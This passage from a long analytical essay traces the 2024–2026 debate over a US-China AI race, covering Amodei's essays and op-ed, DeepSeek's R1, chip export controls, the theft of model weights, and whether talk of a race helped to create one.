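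The value of 1 for an American victory is also open to question. In May 2025, Mateusz, writing on LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, pointed out that the argument for racing combines several claims: that AI can give one country complete dominance, that American dominance would be good, that the United States can achieve it soon enough, and that racing is still the best bet once other countries have reacted. Mateusz doubted that even a very large advantage would be decisive, since the United States had failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker opponents. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* similarly challenges advocates of racing to explain what good it would do for the United States to reach AGI a year or two before China if it then stands by while China catches up.

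If a lead is not decisive, an American victory is worth less than 1 and a Chinese victory is worth more than 0.2. If both are worth 0.5 and the risks are the same as before, racing is worth 0.25 and holding back alone is worth 0.30, so the United States should hold back even while China races.

### Extinction and lasting authoritarianism

Noosphere89 thought the post had passed over the main disagreement, which was whether loss of control is more likely or more dangerous than permanent authoritarianism. Noosphere89 guessed that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50 to 75 percent. Someone with those beliefs might well accept a somewhat higher risk from AI to keep China from winning. Noosphere89 supposed that the people most worried about AI believe the opposite, that the risk of losing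 control is very high and the risk of permanent tyranny is much lower.

Another commenter was not sure that they thought tyranny so unlikely in itself, and wrote out an identity:

P(lasting authoritarianism) = P(lasting authoritarianism, given that control is kept) × P(control is kept).

The identity holds because authoritarianism here means rule by people, and people cannot rule if AI has taken over. Suppose two readers agree that if humans keep control of AI, there is a 60 percent chance that some government will use it to rule forever. The first reader thinks humans have a 90 percent chance of keeping control. That makes the probability of permanent tyranny 54 percent and of loss of control 10 percent, so China looks like the larger problem. The second reader puts the chance of keeping control at 10 percent, which makes the probability of tyranny 6 percent and of loss of control 90 percent.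 The two readers disagree only about alignment. They are equally afraid of the Chinese Communist Party in any future where people are still in charge, though the second may seem relaxed about it.

People may disagree about both the chance of keeping control of AI and the chance of then avoiding tyranny, and the choice of strategy can change both. In the first example of the race, the value of 0.2 for a Chinese victory can be read as a one-in-five chance that it would not end in permanent tyranny, on the assumption that an American victory never would. When the United States joins the race, the chance of keeping control falls from 60 to 50 percent, and the chance of tyranny, given control, falls from 80 to 24 percent. The probability of a future that is both human and free is then 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, compared with 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 if the United States stays out, the same figures as before.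 Amodei concentrates on the large drop in the chance of tyranny, and Tegmark on the lower chance of keeping control. Assuming that an American victory would never end in tyranny makes racing look better, and several commenters would not have accepted that assumption.

Tegmark predicted that people who welcome the replacement of humans by machines would lose a worldwide referendum on it. Bogdan wondered whether a referendum in the 17th century might have stopped the industrial revolution, and whether it would have been right to obey the result. Tegmark wrote that he was "somewhat horrified", and that he thought it especially hypocritical for people who wanted to rush to AGI in the name of democracy to care so little whether the public had agreed to the risk. Bogdan replied that he did not support replacing humanity and would most prefer an internationally coordinated pause, during which AI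 could safely do much of the safety research. He did not know how achievable this was, or how to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of a stable global dictatorship.

Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that even people who considered permanent tyranny far more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing way to control it, and so would China. He argued that the US and China could each keep building more powerful AI that they could control, and that nuclear deterrence would stop either from trying to conquer the other. He thought China's leaders seemed, if anything, more worried about extinction than Western ones, and he had yet to hear a version of the "but China!" argument that made sense to someone who believed the race was a suicide race. Noosphere89 agreed that companies had no excuse for racing in that case, but considered the evidence about China's leaders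 fairly weak and doubted that it would persuade anyone who feared tyranny much more than extinction.

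## January and February 2025: DeepSeek and the argument over chip export controls

In the first weeks of 2025, Amodei defended the part of his plan that a government could act on most easily, keeping advanced chips out of China. On January 6, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), an op-ed he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They told the incoming administration that it could secure a historic advantage for the United States and the free world, and that success could "extend American military pre-eminence". The op-ed names China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. Unlike the 2024 essay, it offers China nothing in return for giving up the competition.

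In their op-ed, Amodei and Pottinger wrote that the existing export controls had slowed China, but that China was evading them, partly through shell companies that set up data centres in countries still able to import the best American chips. They wanted Washington to track exported hardware, and to let data centres in such countries have American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. Sceptics said that customers who found these terms too strict would buy Chinese chips instead. Amodei and Pottinger replied that Huawei's Ascend chips were much less capable than Nvidia's best, and that China seemed unable to make enough even for itself. The head of ASML had said that limits on chip-making equipment would leave China 10 to 15 years behind in high-end manufacturing. Amodei and Pottinger thought whoever advanced most in the next four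 years would be much stronger for decades, because gains in AI would probably compound.

The op-ed also welcomed Trump's promises to speed up data centre construction and cut burdensome regulation, so it called for speeding up American AI development as well as slowing China's.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model on January 20, the day of Trump's inauguration. Few people in the West outside the AI field had heard of the company six months earlier, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who posts on the EA Forum, wrote that it rivalled OpenAI's o1 on key benchmarks and cost about a twenty-seventh as much. Anyone could download its weights,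 the numbers that make up a trained model. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million to train V3, the December model on which it built R1.

By January 27, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. That day Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, erasing a record $600 billion in value. Lovely put the total market loss at nearly $1 trillion, mostly in American companies that supply chips and other AI infrastructure. Many investors had concluded that powerful AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought.

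Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, asked people to calm down about the cost. The widely quoted figure of $5.5 million was the estimated cost of renting the computing power for V3's training run. It left out DeepSeek's own cluster of chips, the further training that turned V3 into R1, the engineers' pay and the data. He also thought the news should have helped Nvidia, since a more efficient method gets more out of every chip. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made the same point by citing the Jevons paradox, in which people often use more of something once it becomes more efficient. According to a research group that Lovely cited, the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip had risen after V3 came out.

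The investors' reasoning also threatened the case for export controls, because denying China chips would achieve little if good AI hardly needed them.

### Amodei's account of DeepSeek

Amodei replied on January 29 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the new models made the controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week before. He began with scaling laws, illustrating them with made-up numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent.

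Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to get the same result for less. If one of these doubles efficiency, a company can reach 40 percent for $5 million instead of $10 million. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms made compute about 1.68 times as effective each year, and by 2025 he guessed about four times. He argued that companies don't keep the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much to them that they spend at least as much as before to get one.

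Training methods also change from time to time. Until 2023, companies mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began to add a reinforcement learning stage, which rewards a model for chains of thought that lead to correct answers in subjects like mathematics and coding. They were still spending so little on this stage that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a short time, therefore, any company with a strong pretrained model could build a good reasoning model cheaply. Amodei thought R1 was an example of this, and that V3 was the more impressive engineering.

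He then compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, an equally good model should cost about $7.5 million after a year in which costs fell by a factor of four. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so the trend predicts a training cost of about $3.75 million for a model like V3. DeepSeek reported nearly $6 million. By this reckoning, its costs were on trend at best, and the new development was that a Chinese company had reached the lower costs first.

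Amodei thought it fair to say that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money. The 7-to-10-month figure is the time between Anthropic's training of Sonnet and DeepSeek's training of V3. He thought Sonnet was still notably better, so the figure could understate the gap. Researchers at leading American companies told Lovely much the same about costs, and one said that nothing about DeepSeek's result was unexpected. Lovely inferred that American companies had already found similar savings and had been earning healthy profit margins, which DeepSeek now threatened.

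A commenter on LessWrong found it strange that Amodei's essay left out R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI reasoning, considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. The commenter wondered whether the big laboratories already knew that the method would work, or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. R1-Zero suggests that a laboratory with a strong pretrained model can learn to make it reason without copying an American laboratory, which makes a lead in methods harder to protect. It doesn't weaken his argument about chips, since reinforcement learning also improves with more compute.

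### A bipolar or a unipolar world

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought several American companies would definitely have enough chips by then, and that what happened next would depend on whether China did too.

Amodei wrote that if China could get millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" on each side. He thought this balance might not last, because China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it already had a large industrial base. It might then take a commanding lead in everything. If China could not get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have AI this powerful.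 They might be able to make their lead durable, because AI can eventually help to build smarter AI. Amodei argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, so the controls would be the most important factor in whether the world became unipolar or bipolar.

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected that these were not the only choices. American companies were also building AI for the military, and OpenAI had partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. The author asked why nobody could imagine people choosing not to turn AI into a weapon, and suggested that Americans start by restraining their own companies. Amodei argued that China could devote more to military AI, so the example of OpenAI doesn't refute him. But his essay offers no evidence for the comparison beyond China's industrial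 base and unspecified strategic advantages.

The essay does not discuss alignment, and in both of its scenarios the AI does what its owners want. Readers on LessWrong could have added a third scenario, in which the AI obeys neither government. Tegmark and his critics had argued the previous autumn over the assumption that AI would obey its owners.

Amodei had also changed his offer to share the benefits of AI. In 2024, he wanted other countries to receive them in exchange for supporting the democracies' strategy. Now he wrote in a footnote that everyone should benefit, including people in authoritarian countries, and that the goal was only to stop their governments from gaining military dominance. A week later, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that an American company could rent its model to Chinese users for work on cancer drugs or energy, but refuse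 requests about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. This would be better for Chinese patients than the earlier bargain, though their access would still depend on a foreign company that could end it at any time.

### Whether the controls were working

DeepSeek's success looked like proof that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as Amodei's essay, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to learn to do more with less computing power. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, agreed in *AI Geopolitics debate! My conversation with China's Victor Gao* that this was possible. He also pointed out that stricter controls would help Anthropic.

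Amodei argued that DeepSeek's performance did not mean that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and concluded that a shortage of chips was not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. The chips were reportedly of three kinds. Washington had never allowed exports of the H100 to China, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and could sell it to China until Washington closed that loophole in October 2023. The H20, which is poor for training but good for running finished models, was still legal to sell to China, and Amodei wanted it banned. He took this mix as evidence that the controls were working and that Washington was closing the loopholes, since otherwise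 DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s.

Others gave similar accounts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) emphasised that DeepSeek acquired most of the chips it used for training when selling them to China was still legal. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) noted that the company already had Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, openly called the chip embargo his main constraint. Liang's remark seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than its American competitors, though both can be true if Liang was thinking of the models he wanted to build next.

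Amodei thought smuggling was a weaker objection to the export controls than it seemed, because the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that people can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and that a million chips might also be physically difficult to smuggle.

Marcus disputed the premise that powerful AI needs so many chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thought that with the right software a few hundred chips, or even dozens, might be enough. He called 2026 and 2027 "made up dates" and offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that AI would not be smarter than almost all humans by the end of 2027. If he is right about the chips, no export control could keep such a system from China for long. But nobody had found that software, and with the methods available in 2025,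 companies with more compute got better results.

Better methods help both countries. If both double their efficiency, the one with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective compute. But training a given model also takes less compute each year, so the country behind can eventually do it. Amodei estimates that the compute required falls to a quarter of the previous year's level. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute can train a model roughly 20 months after its rival does, since log 10 / log 4 is about 1.66 years. This assumes that the follower learns of each improvement as quickly as the leader and that its own supply of chips does not grow.

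Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists, later wrote about the same competition in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. According to the summary in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimated that America had about ten times as much compute as China, and thought export policy could move that advantage anywhere between 1.7-fold and thirtyfold. By the same arithmetic, a 1.7-fold advantage means a lead of less than five months, and a thirtyfold advantage means about 29 months. Export controls look very important by this measure, though even a strict policy would give America a lead of a couple of years at most.

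Mowshowitz relayed an estimate that a company following a leader needs only about a tenth of the leader's compute, because it can copy what worked. If that is right, a tenfold compute advantage would delay the follower only by the time it takes to copy. He suggested, not very hopefully, that American companies could keep their best models for internal use.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that China could also compensate with cheaper electricity. It said that even if China stayed a generation behind, a chip 25 percent as efficient would still be the better choice for running models wherever power costs less than 25 percent as much. But cheap power is little use to a country that can't make or buy enough chips, though it might matter a great deal to a company choosing where to put its data centres.

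### A Chinese engineer's reply

Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* says Amodei's essay attracted perhaps more attention in China than in the United States. It reports that in several WeChat groups the writer belonged to, many leading Chinese AI engineers and investors thought Amodei was not entirely wrong but had left out important facts and was being small-minded. One member wrote, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." Another listed Amodei with Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang as American executives calling for restrictions on Chinese AI, and concluded that the field was now about politics and picking sides.

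Many people in these groups shared a rebuttal by one engineer, who nonetheless agreed with much of the essay. He thought DeepSeek had pushed known techniques to their limits rather than made a revolutionary breakthrough, and that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have done the same in 2024 or 2025. He also conceded that the export controls made it harder to get high-end chips and might delay some breakthroughs.

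But he thought the delay would not be decisive. One country might be able to stop another from developing nuclear weapons, but he saw AI as more like energy, semiconductors or cloud computing, where many countries gradually build similar infrastructure. Published papers and open code had already spread the essential knowledge, and he argued that DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero's level even without access to OpenAI's data. Controls might change the pace of development, but the United States would not monopolise AI, and Europe, Japan and India would have it too.

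Amodei does not really dispute the long-run forecast. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The two men mainly disagree about whether there is a critical period. A two-year delay is a commercial setback if AI spreads like electricity, but it could be decisive if the first country to have powerful AI can use it to gain a lasting military advantage.

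Evidence from one engineer and a few chat groups shows that some people who build AI in China understood Amodei's policy as aimed at them, though it can't show what China's government thought. Amodei had called these people "smart, curious researchers" and did not want to treat them as adversaries. In the interview, he said his concern was with authoritarian government, not Chinese people, and that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

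### Stolen models

Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared the essay on LessWrong, said one thing in it seemed wrong. If models smarter than almost all humans appeared in 2026 or 2027, he wrote, China and several others would by default be able to steal the first of them almost immediately. On this view, a unipolar world could end within days of beginning, because a thief could copy a finished model's files without the chips or the months it took to train it.

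Stein-Perlman also gave the most charitable answer, that China probably wouldn't have enough compute to compete even with a stolen model. If the United States had enough chips to run 10 million copies and China had a tenth of the compute, China could run 1 million. That would put China at a serious disadvantage in an economic or scientific competition. But even a small number of copies in careless hands might be enough to cause a disaster, whether through loss of control or a dangerous use such as designing a biological weapon.

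On ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider asked Amodei about the theft of model weights. Amodei had said on an earlier podcast that a state could steal them if it made this its top priority. He now thought that keeping the most powerful models from state thieves for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which would get better at defending computer systems. Schneider was doubtful, because the American government had failed to protect a cabinet secretary's emails and Chinese hackers could listen to American phone calls. Amodei added that running a stolen model would not be difficult, but using it to develop the next one would be much harder.

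By his own account, Anthropic was not ready for such an attack. Its safety policy set out a series of security levels, and in February 2025 the company was at the second, which he described as strong but relatively ordinary for a technology company. The third level was meant to stop skilled non-state thieves, and only the fourth and fifth were meant to stop states. So Stein-Perlman's "by default" was accurate at the time. Without better security, export controls would limit how many copies of a model China could run, but would not stop it from stealing the model.

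### Slowing China and winning the race

Amodei's essay makes two claims that are easily confused in this debate: that export controls slow down a dangerous competitor, and that the United States should use the time it gains to win the race to powerful AI. He writes that controls are not a way to "duck the competition", and that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail".

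Mowshowitz accepted the claim about slowing China but rejected the one about winning. He strongly supported export controls, and regarded dropping them as surrender "both to China and to the AIs". But he thought the biggest danger was that the United States would panic and build superintelligence as fast as possible to beat China, with no plausible plan for keeping humans in control afterwards. There were early signs of this. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said DeepSeek showed that Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Altman announced that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Mowshowitz took Altman to mean that OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions.

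He suggested other ways to stay ahead without risking safety. The most obvious was immigration, since the United States could try to hire away DeepSeek's engineers. He also mocked Trump's threat to impose tariffs of up to 100 percent on chips from Taiwan, which would restrict America's own supply while it was trying to restrict China's. He was more hopeful than Amodei about talking to China. DeepSeek had signed a government-backed institute's safety commitments, which included research on loss of control. They weren't legally binding, but he thought they were a very good sign that agreements were possible.

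The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wanted the United States to supply its allies with as much computing power as possible, but also to lift the controls on chips for running models, a proposal in which he admitted having a financial interest. Marcus doubted that the controls worked. He also thought that no country could still win the race to build ever larger language models, so the country that invented something better would take the lead.

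In *alesziegler's quick takes* on the EA Forum, alesziegler argued that chip controls make sense only for someone who is very confident that superintelligence built in the United States, or in a democracy, would turn out well for humanity, and less confident about superintelligence built in China. He preferred the American political system to the Chinese one but found such confidence "wholly unfounded". This is a good objection to using controls to win. It is weaker against Mowshowitz, who could expect American superintelligence to be a disaster and still want China further behind, so that the United States had less reason to hurry. The value of the controls then depends on whether Washington and the companies slow down.

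A participant in that discussion similarly argued that chip controls would make a lot of sense as leverage if the United States were trying to get China to agree to a mutual pause, but that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration intended to do so. Another thought the United States should have offered an international framework first and imposed controls explicitly because China refused it, so that Beijing would know how to get them lifted. Imposing controls without such an offer, this participant argued, made cooperation harder. Defenders answered that countries routinely refuse to sell military technology to their rivals, and that an individual who supports or opposes controls can't choose the rest of American policy. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argued that controls reduce existential risk even if they antagonise China, and that the United States could "sort of"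 restrict chips and talk to China at the same time.

Alexander's figures also apply to the argument, often made by American politicians and companies, that competition with China is a reason not to regulate AI. According to Strange Loop Canon, he argues that safety regulation would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training. At Amodei's rate of progress, a 2 percent increase equals about five days of progress. Someone who opposes safety rules for fear of losing to China, but supports selling it chips, would therefore give up months of the American lead through chip sales while trying to avoid losing a few days to regulation. The calculation covers only modest rules like these, not the kind of pause Tegmark wanted.

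### Whether a race is inevitable

In the interview, published on February 5, ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls after warning about racing. He said the two views weren't really opposed. He still worried about a race, above all one in which the United States and China were evenly matched, because then nothing would stop either from pushing ahead with a technology of such economic and military value.

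Western companies can escape this trap because one law can bind them all. If Congress requires a safety test, every American company must run it and knows that its competitors must too. No authority can bind the United States and China in the same way, and Amodei described their relations as "Hobbesian international anarchy". He said that by default they would race to build AI as fast as they could. He thought the United States should still try to cooperate with China, and that treaties or shared goals might make things 10 percent safer. But he understood that China had shown little interest when American officials raised AI safety.

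Amodei agreed with opponents of AI legislation that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed itself down. A country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, and acceleration leaves less time for care. Export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. With a two-year lead, the largest he considered feasible, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe. Aschenbrenner had made the same argument for a buffer the year before, and it brought Amodei closer to Mowshowitz than his essay had. It also means that the "long-lasting lead" in the essay would depend on how the United States used a short one. Amodei said the world would eventually need some form of international governance, which he hoped the United States could negotiate from a position of strength.

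Amodei thought a truly convincing demonstration that AI was an imminent danger to civilisation might persuade the American and Chinese governments to pause. The existing arguments worried him, but he thought they were nowhere near strong enough to do so. He told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task should be to develop that evidence", and he expected to learn a lot about the danger within a year and a half.

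This standard would be hard for people who want to slow down to meet. Evidence that would convince two hostile governments may appear only once a system is powerful enough to do serious harm, and a commenter under Mowshowitz's post feared that it would take an actual humanitarian disaster. Still, Amodei had said what evidence would change his mind, a question Tegmark avoided when Akash asked him.

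### The predictions by late 2026

In December 2026, Amodei's forecast for 2026 and 2027 still had a year to run, as did the bet Marcus had offered. Anthropic's wording soon became more cautious than the op-ed's. The op-ed said AI would "likely" be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027, but in a March 2025 submission to the US government, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". A year later, Amodei mostly stood by his expectations. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, he still expected his country of geniuses within a few years, and possibly in 2026.

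The idea that AI would help build better AI has gained support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026, reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. It also says that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that this may never happen. Amodei's argument that a temporary lead could become durable also requires the leader's AI to speed up research by more than the follower gains from copying, and faster research at one American company doesn't establish that.

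Amodei's predictions about chips have a mixed record. In April 2025, Washington banned exports of the H20, as he had urged, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Later that year, after Washington had relented, Beijing refused the chip, a decision Mowshowitz discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. Amodei's essay had claimed that only American controls could limit China's supply. Beijing's refusal showed otherwise, although it is hard to say whether China would have turned down better chips.

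The essay dealt with smugglers and loopholes, but an American president could also relax the controls. In January 2026, the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Amodei told Bloomberg that this was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The Chinese engineer had rejected that kind of comparison a year earlier.

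## 2025: Did talk of a race help to create one?

In early 2025, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, used *evhub's Shortform*, his LessWrong page for brief posts, to ask readers what the company should be doing differently. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic was "partially responsible for an increased international race", because Amodei had advocated an entente strategy and spoken well of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.

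The commenter was unsure what Anthropic should do instead, but wanted it either to approach Chinese AI leaders about cooperation or to explain honestly why it thought an entente was inevitable or desirable. Amodei expects the physical world to slow AI down, so the commenter asked how the winner of the race would gain a military advantage quickly enough. They also asked what would happen if the United States raced ahead, learned that it could not safely go further, and then needed China's cooperation, which would probably be harder to get than in 2025.

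No Anthropic employee seems to have answered. Hubinger had said he would read everything but probably not reply, to avoid revealing private information, so the silence is weak evidence of what the company thought.

A user called J Bostock was harsher in the same thread, reading *Machines of Loving Grace* as a call for the US government to seek global hegemony through AI. Bostock thought this possibly worse than anything OpenAI or Google DeepMind had said. Bostock also wrote that race dynamics are "deeply hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a race helps to bring it about, and that a company drawn into an arms race against its will should at least say so publicly. Amodei had proposed a coalition of democracies rather than American rule, but he did want that coalition to have military superiority.

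The worry that talk could speed up a race is older than Anthropic. *International cooperation AI arms race* (2013), from the Foundational Research Institute, suggested that charities might want to work on preventing such a race, but shouldn't publicise the idea too openly in case they accelerated it. Ten years later, *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a post on the EA Forum, criticised a Center for AI Safety newsletter on similar grounds, saying that some ways of describing the competition hid important truths and encouraged people to think in terms of conflict.

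### Who was already talking about a race

Amodei did not start American talk of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) dates it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021, a federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022, two years before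 Amodei published his essay.

Mateusz argues that what people meant by an AI race changed in 2024. Before then, they might have meant ordinary economic competition. Many then began to mean a race for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one country dominate the world. Mateusz thinks Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays did more than any other documents to spread the view that the United States should seek such an advantage even if its rivals respond by racing too.

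Mateusz does not measure the essays' influence, for example by counting how often officials cited them. According to Transformer, the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it was already familiar in Washington when the essays appeared. Transformer still calls Amodei "a key player" in promoting these ideas. He may have made them more respectable among people worried about AI safety, who would not have accepted them from a defence contractor, but nobody has tested this.

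### Whether China was racing to AGI

Amodei's words could hardly have made China race harder if it was already racing as hard as it could, but most of the specialists Transformer interviewed think it was not. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

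These documents can't rule out a secret effort, because a government can leave its most important project out of a published plan. The state's handling of chips is better evidence. A state project to reach AGI by scaling would have to pool the country's computing power, and Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted attempt to do so. Such a project would also need very large data centres, which are hard to hide.

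Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that bigger language models will lead to it. He and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

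Mateusz came to a similar view in the spring of 2025, writing that the Chinese Communist Party had not said clearly whether it wanted the kind of AI that confers world dominance, and that it treated AI as one major priority among many. A footnote gives an exception: some local governments had announced policies on AGI. Garrison Lovely had earlier pointed out that when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project, it cited no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

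But China's restraint may be partly a result of the export controls Amodei supports. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that relying entirely on scale would not make sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Export controls are one reason for the shortage of chips, and if the shortage is holding the laboratories back, they might race once they had enough. The specialists' evidence weakens the claim that China was racing to AGI, but it doesn't show what China would do if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

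China may instead be a fast follower, letting others find what works and then copying it. Scott Alexander thinks so, according to Strange Loop Canon. The podcaster Steve Hsu, in remarks quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race*, described a "quiet confidence" in China. He said people there expect to lag in the most advanced chip-making machines for some years but aren't really worried, because China has national plans to make the chips, build the data centres and power them. He also said that American restrictions had helped Chinese companies by drawing them together. His evidence is what people told him, and people facing an embargo have good reason to sound confident.

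A fast follower speeds up when the leader does, even if its government hasn't decided to race. That would make American companies partly responsible for China's pace, but mainly through the models they build. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* argues that an American sprint would probably succeed, because only one side is racing, but that it might also create the race its supporters said they were trying to avoid.

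### How Beijing might have read Amodei

Amodei's words could cause a race most directly if Chinese leaders took them as a statement of American intentions. International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a 2026 critique on the EA Forum, criticizes Amodei for not discussing this at all.

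Amodei also gave Chinese readers a specific reason to fear an American victory. *China derangement syndrome*, a LessWrong post, sorts the reasons Americans give for worrying about a Chinese victory. Most fear that China would conquer or dominate other countries. Another possible reason is that powerful AI would protect the Chinese government from being overthrown, whereas an American victory would let the United States replace it. According to the post, a quotation from Amodei points to this reason "with unusual directness".

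Showing that this changed China's behaviour would take an official document or an adviser's account linking a decision to American statements, or a sudden shift of money and chips towards AGI after October 2024. The closest evidence so far is an anecdote from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. She was at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

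This is good evidence that American race talk can weaken the position of cautious people in China, but the participant was complaining about an official White House document. A chief executive's essay would presumably matter less. The 2026 five-year plan's reference to general AI came after Amodei's essay, but it is too mild to suggest alarm, and local governments had already taken up the subject. The Chinese engineers whom Amodei annoyed in January 2025 were reacting to his demand for export controls, which would have hurt them whatever reasons he gave.

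### Whether Washington took up the frame

Amodei's essay might also have contributed to a race by influencing American officials, whose statements Beijing has more reason to fear than his. The Biden administration's policy resembled what he proposed. It treated AGI as something the United States must reach first and chips as the way to hold China back. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Transformer says the administration's approach reflected Anthropic's worldview.

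Resemblance doesn't show who influenced whom. Transformer names many other people and institutions that shaped the policy, including Schmidt, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. RAND and the Georgetown center received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with close ties to Anthropic that is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Amodei belonged to a circle of people who held similar views and spoke to the same officials. His essay could have strengthened a policy that was already in force, but the administration that liked it best had three months left in office when the essay came out.

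The Trump administration kept talking about a race but changed its purpose. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. A commenter under the LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* found it odd that the government was relaxing chip controls when chips seemed to be the main constraint on China.

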